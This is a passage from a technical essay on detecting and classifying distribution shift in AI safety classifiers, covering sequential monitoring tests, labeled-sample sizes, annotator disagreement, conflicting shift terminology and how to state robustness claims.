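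Lₜ comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are valid at all times simultaneously. The operator can therefore check after every label without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If the error rate has not risen by more than ε, the chance that the procedure ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. The guarantee holds for any type of shift, and labels can arrive late or in batches. If the operator tracks the miss rate and the false positive rate separately, a shift that increases neither, such as a rise in harmful requests of familiar kinds, should not trigger an alarm.

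Under gradual drift, the procedure tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. If the miss rate was 10% for six months and 40% for the next month, the average over seven months is only about 14%. An operator can avoid this delay by repeatedly starting new tests, but must then accept an occasional false alarm. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay depends inversely on how much the average loss rises, so large increases are quicker to detect.

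*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method that also helps identify the type of shift. It calculates a p-value for each new labeled example, roughly the share of earlier examples on which the model did at least as badly. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that they aren't. In the simplest bet on low p-values, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

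The full system runs two such monitors. One uses labels and reweights earlier examples to allow for covariate shift. The other uses only the inputs. Together they give a diagnosis:

| Inputs-only monitor | Labeled monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which reweighting can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

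The diagnosis can be wrong if inputs and rules change together, as they may when an operator launches in a new country. Both monitors would raise an alarm, and the operator would attribute the alarms to the change in inputs alone.

Prinster and colleagues compared their system with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three tabular datasets, including ones on medical costs and bicycle rentals. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, their system detected concept shifts after an average of 116, 190 and 173 examples, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the other method. The advantage mostly disappeared when the two methods instead controlled the average time between false alarms, with delays of 102, 156 and 143 examples for versions based on their system and 111, 154 and 193 for the other method. None of the datasets involved safety classifiers, and both methods received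 a label for every example, which few operators of a busy chatbot could provide.

Both methods also assume more independence than messages in a conversation have. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that examples are independent. Prinster and colleagues' theory, as corrected in a later version, requires that new data not depend on the order of earlier data, but a user's next message often depends on the order of the earlier ones. An operator can reduce the problem by labeling messages from separate conversations.

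### What a small labeled sample settles

With a few thousand labels, a deployer can tell which of the three causes produced the example filter's extra flags. Suppose people label a random 400 of the day's 27,800 flagged requests. About 65% of the flags would be correct if harmful requests had increased, in either familiar or new wording, but only about 32% if harmless chemistry questions had. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the difference would be clear.

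To tell whether the additional harmful requests use new or familiar wording, the operator also needs labels for unflagged requests. In a random sample of 2,000 unflagged requests, reviewers would find about 4 harmful ones if the additional requests were of familiar kinds and about 24 if many used new wording. The operator would therefore need about 2,400 labels in all to learn whether the filter was still within its limits.

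The operator can check whether the rules have changed by having people relabel texts stored from before the shift. If the new labels differ from the old ones more often than two labelers normally disagree, the cause is probably concept shift. But a random sample can miss a small change that matters. Banning about 0.13% of traffic was enough to push the example filter's recall below its limit, and a random sample of 1,000 old texts would contain only about one newly banned request. A sample concentrated on subjects near the edge of the policy would contain more.

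The people who label the sample also need up-to-date knowledge. If they had not heard about the gas from the cleaning product, they would label the questions harmless, as the classifier did, and the sample would show no loss of recall.

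## Where do the taxonomies break down?

The standard types of shift are hard to apply when several things change at once, when the type depends on what counts as the input, when people disagree about the correct label, or when the classifier itself causes the change. Even when the type is clear, a shift can do a lot of damage or almost none.

### Several changes at once

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an e-commerce company that used a model to predict which customers would leave. A few months later, the company found that the model had become much less accurate for customers who joined after a marketing campaign. Its analysts identified two types of shift, one of which was a covariate shift, because the campaign had attracted a different mix of customers.

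When the traffic mix and the rules change together, how much of the loss is attributed to each depends on the method. Suppose a chatbot launches in a country that bans insults to politicians. Such insults make up 1% of the old traffic and 10% of the new, and the classifier allows them all, as the old rules required. The new mix alone would cause no errors and the new rules alone would cause errors on 1% of traffic, but together they cause errors on 10%. The other 9 percentage points can be attributed to either change, depending on which is counted first.

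*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that compares the old and new labels on a shared mix of inputs. The method weights each input in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the input's probabilities before and after the shift. In the example, insults make up 1.9% of the mix.

| Method | Points due to the new mix | Points due to the new rules |
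|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first, then the rules | 0 | 10 |
| Change the rules first, then the mix | 9 | 1 |
| Compare labels on the shared mix | 8.1 | 1.9 |

The operator doesn't need to choose between these answers. A classifier that accepts policy text might avoid all 10 points of error once the operator adds the ban, even though two of the methods attribute most of that error to the mix. The operator can use a labeled sample to measure how many errors a repair removes, whatever caused them. None of the methods can compare old and new labels for inputs that occur only after the shift, such as messages in a new language.

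### One new harm, three types

The type of a shift also depends on what the classifier scores. Suppose experts recognise a new kind of fraud, in which someone uses a chatbot over several weeks to isolate an elderly relative and gain control of the relative's money. Other people get the idea from news reports. The operator already prohibits messages that ask for help cheating someone out of money, and it now decides that a whole conversation can be harmful even if no single message breaks a rule.

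For a classifier that reads single messages, this is a covariate shift. More messages are requests for help with this fraud, but each message has the same correct label as before.

For a probe that reads activations, the same event can be a concept shift. Suppose the activations are identical for honest and fraudulent requests for a letter about a will. Before the news reports, the chatbot received 1,000 such requests a day, 100 of them fraudulent. Afterwards it still received 1,000 a day, but 500 were fraudulent. These activations were as common as before, but the chance that a request producing them was harmful rose from 10% to 50%.

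For a classifier that reads whole conversations, the event changes both factors, so it fits neither type. More conversations involve the fraud, and some conversations that used to count as harmless now count as harmful.

The difference between text and activations follows from a formula. If z stands for the activations and x for a text that produces them, then:

p(y | z) = Σ p(y | x) p(x | z)

The news reports changed p(x | z), the mix of texts that produce the same activations. This would not matter if all those texts were equally likely to be harmful. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) call a representation "sufficient" if it keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. If a representation is sufficient, a covariate shift over inputs is also a covariate shift over the representation. They warn that a learned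 representation can lose some of this information.

An operator can settle the question by defining x as whatever the classifier receives. The type of shift then helps show which repairs are possible. The message classifier may need no repair if it already catches these requests. The probe cannot separate requests with identical activations at any threshold, so the operator would have to use another layer or a classifier that reads the text. The conversation classifier needs the new rule.

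A missing variable can account for much of the accuracy a model loses when it is applied to real data from a new place. Liu and colleagues trained a model on Californian census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and they attributed 89% of the drop to a change in p(y | x). When they added a variable for English proficiency and retrained the model, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable made no significant difference when they compared California with South Dakota.

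Liu and colleagues expect fewer such shifts in language tasks, because a text usually contains most of the information that determines its label. This is less true when a safety label depends on the user's purpose, as with the locked phone. A fixed classifier cannot accept a new variable, but an operator can add a monitor that uses one, such as the user's earlier conversations.

### Conflicting names

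Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, so p(y | x) stays fixed while p(x) and p(y) may change. This is covariate shift by the usual definition, but they call it "concept drift". That name fits Webb and colleagues' broad definition, but a reader who takes it to mean concept shift might rewrite the policy when the detector's problem is unfamiliar wording.

Their assumption also relies on a fixed guarded model. A jailbreak succeeds only if the guarded model complies, so a new model could turn a successful jailbreak into a failed one. Piet and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the guarded model as fixed and letting their detector classify failed attempts either way.

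Other names conflict too. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" for a change in p(x | y) that leaves p(y) alone, so the earlier example of new slang could be called covariate shift, concept shift or conditional shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that covariate shift and label shift overlap unless the definition of covariate shift requires p(x | y) to change. Wibowo and colleagues found similar confusion in reinforcement learning, where "distributional shift" can refer to differences between datasets, sequences of actions or the situations a program encounters.

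Authors can avoid most of this confusion by stating which factors changed and which stayed the same. For example, "New wording changed p(x | harmful), but p(y) and p(y | x) stayed the same" is clear whatever name the reader uses for the shift.

### Disputed labels

People often disagree about what the correct label is, which makes a concept shift hard to recognise. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people independently decided whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse in 27,819 cases, and they disagreed in 4,032 (14.5%). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that even board-certified psychiatrists did not reach a reliable consensus on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate.

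Using language models as labelers does not remove the problem. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the replies.

Disagreement on this scale can hide a real change in the rules. Suppose two people disagree about whether a text is harmful 14.5% of the time, and one of them relabels 1,000 texts that the other labeled last year. About 145 labels will differ even if the rules are the same. If new rules reverse the correct label on 2% of texts, about 159 will differ, but that many could easily differ by chance under the old rules. The operator would need about 5,000 texts to detect the change reliably, even if it knew the normal rate of disagreement exactly.

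If the operator has both versions of the rules, it can ask the same people to label each text under both. Most differences between people then cancel out. This doesn't work when the written policy stays the same but people gradually interpret it differently.

A change of labelers can also look like a concept shift. Suppose 30% of one age group and 60% of another consider a text harmful. If the groups are equally represented, 45% of labelers consider it harmful, and the majority label is "harmless". If the second group grows to 80% of the labelers and nobody changes their mind, the figure rises to 54% and the majority label becomes "harmful".

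Oesterling and colleagues found that groups of raters differed in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

To find out why people disagree, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's labels and compared the rules it learned. They distinguish three causes:

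- Some people misunderstood the task. They rated the whole exchange, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply.
- The policy was unclear. It did not specify whether changing the subject was an adequate response to a harmful message.
- People had different values, which clearer instructions would not change.

The operator can correct a misunderstanding or rewrite an unclear policy, but when values differ it has to decide whose judgement to follow. The method provides evidence but not proof. In tests, the simple models matched only 71–83% of language models' labels.

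An operator can still define concept shift as a change in the share of people who consider a text harmful. Measuring that change requires the same mix of people to label the text each time. With 123 people, the share has a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 70% would be clear but a rise to 55% would not.

### When the classifier causes the change

If users rephrase requests after a refusal, the deployment data depend on the classifier. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) therefore makes the ratio between the two distributions depend on the classifier, h:

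ω(x, h) = p(x after people respond to h) / p(x in training)

If users change their inputs in response to the classifier but the correct label for each input stays the same, the result is still a covariate shift, and the expected loss is the training loss with each input weighted by ω. But the size of the shift depends on the classifier's settings, so test results at one threshold may not hold at another. The standard types describe the shift that results from the users' reaction, while Wibowo and colleagues' transitions and the theory of performative prediction describe the process that produces it.

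When users react to the classifier, the shift is also more likely to reach the worst case under the B-fold bound, in which the miss rate grows by the full factor of B. Users who repeat whatever gets through increase only the misses, whereas a news event usually also increases some requests that the classifier catches. If the missed texts become three times as common among harmful requests, the example filter's miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, which is the limit for B = 3.

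### Type and damage

Shifts of the same type can do very different amounts of damage. In the MOOD tests, one classifier's recall on new kinds of harm ranged from 0% to 83%. The effect also depends on the classifier. Of Leong's five shifts, the automated attack was the slowest to detect with DeBERTa and the quickest with Llama Guard 3. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) explains that a covariate shift can help or hurt a model, and that its strength cannot in general be defined separately from the model.

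Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods of training models on tabular data, using more than 86,000 configurations. The table gives their results for seven shifts. The last column shows how well a configuration's accuracy before the shift predicted its accuracy afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1 (R²).

| Shift and prediction task | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss due to p(y given x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
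| Younger to older Californians, income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| 2010 to 2017, public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| California to Oregon, accident severity | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana, public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii, change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| California to Puerto Rico, income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| New York to Bogotá, length of taxi rides | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

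The type of shift did not predict how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell more under the shift from younger to older Californians, a pure covariate shift that the researchers created by resampling, than under two shifts dominated by changes in p(y | x). The type of shift was more closely related to whether the old test results remained useful. R² was highest for the two shifts dominated by changes in p(x), although two cases are weak evidence.

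The best method also varied. In an earlier study of images, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models. They tested three kinds of shift:

- A misleading association in the training data disappears. For example, most ellipses in training are blue, but ellipses in the test can be any colour.
- A feature that was rare in training becomes common.
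- A feature that was absent from training appears.

No method was always best. Altering the training images with CycleGAN worked best against misleading associations, while pretraining on a large image collection worked best when rare features became common. Results varied even within one kind of shift. On a dataset of coloured shapes, every method recognised colours perfectly on shapes missing from training, but not shapes in colours missing from training.

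Wibowo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where the ranking of the three learning programs they tested depended on which component of the environment changed. All three studies mostly compare ways of training or adapting a model, so an operator cannot use their rankings to choose a fixed safety classifier. The rankings are still a good reason not to generalise from one shift to another of the same type.

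### Types as testable assumptions

The types of shift remain useful as assumptions that justify particular repairs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, introduces covariate shift as an assumption, which it calls natural where the input causes the label. Covariate shift justifies predicting the new miss rate from the old miss rate on each kind of text, and label shift justifies estimating the harmful share from the number of flags. Measuring errors directly would show that something was wrong, but not which of these methods would work.

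Each assumption also has a consequence that the operator can test. Label shift, for example, implies that recall is unchanged. In the scam example, labeling about 1,700 random requests would be enough to show that recall had fallen, because roughly 50 would be harmful and the filter would miss 15 or 16 of them instead of about 5.

The operator also needs to test the repair, because it can fail even when the assumption is correct. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) studies a repair that adjusts a model's internal features to resemble those from training. It reports failures on images with an added black border, even though the border rarely changes the correct label.

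### A complete robustness claim

A claim that a classifier is "robust to distribution shift" could refer to almost any test. Wibowo and colleagues recommend that such claims specify when the change occurred, which components changed and how. A claim about a safety classifier also needs to specify its inputs, its error limits and anything the operator adjusted. The following claim is for the example filter facing a change in wording:

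| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Input and label | Single English requests, labeled under the current policy |
| What changes | The share of harmful requests in unusual wording |
| What stays the same | The correct labels, the mix of harmless requests, and recall on each kind of wording |
| Timing | One change, with no further reaction from users |
| Size | From 11% to at most 28% of harmful requests |
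| Error limits | Recall of at least 80% and a false positive rate of at most 1.5% |
| Operator's settings | Same weights and threshold, with no policy text or monitors |

The earlier limit of one third on the share of requests with unusual wording assumes that the recall figures of 95% and 50% are exact. If the operator measured each on 400 requests, the overall recall would have a margin of error of about 2 points. The operator should therefore claim tolerance only up to a share of about 28%, where the estimated recall is 82%.

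The claim does not cover requests in Tamil or users who learn which wording gets through. Hodge and colleagues similarly argue that an autonomous system's safety claims apply only within stated operating conditions, so the system must detect when it leaves them. For this filter, that means regularly labeling a sample of traffic, including unflagged requests, to check how many of the harmful ones use unusual wording.
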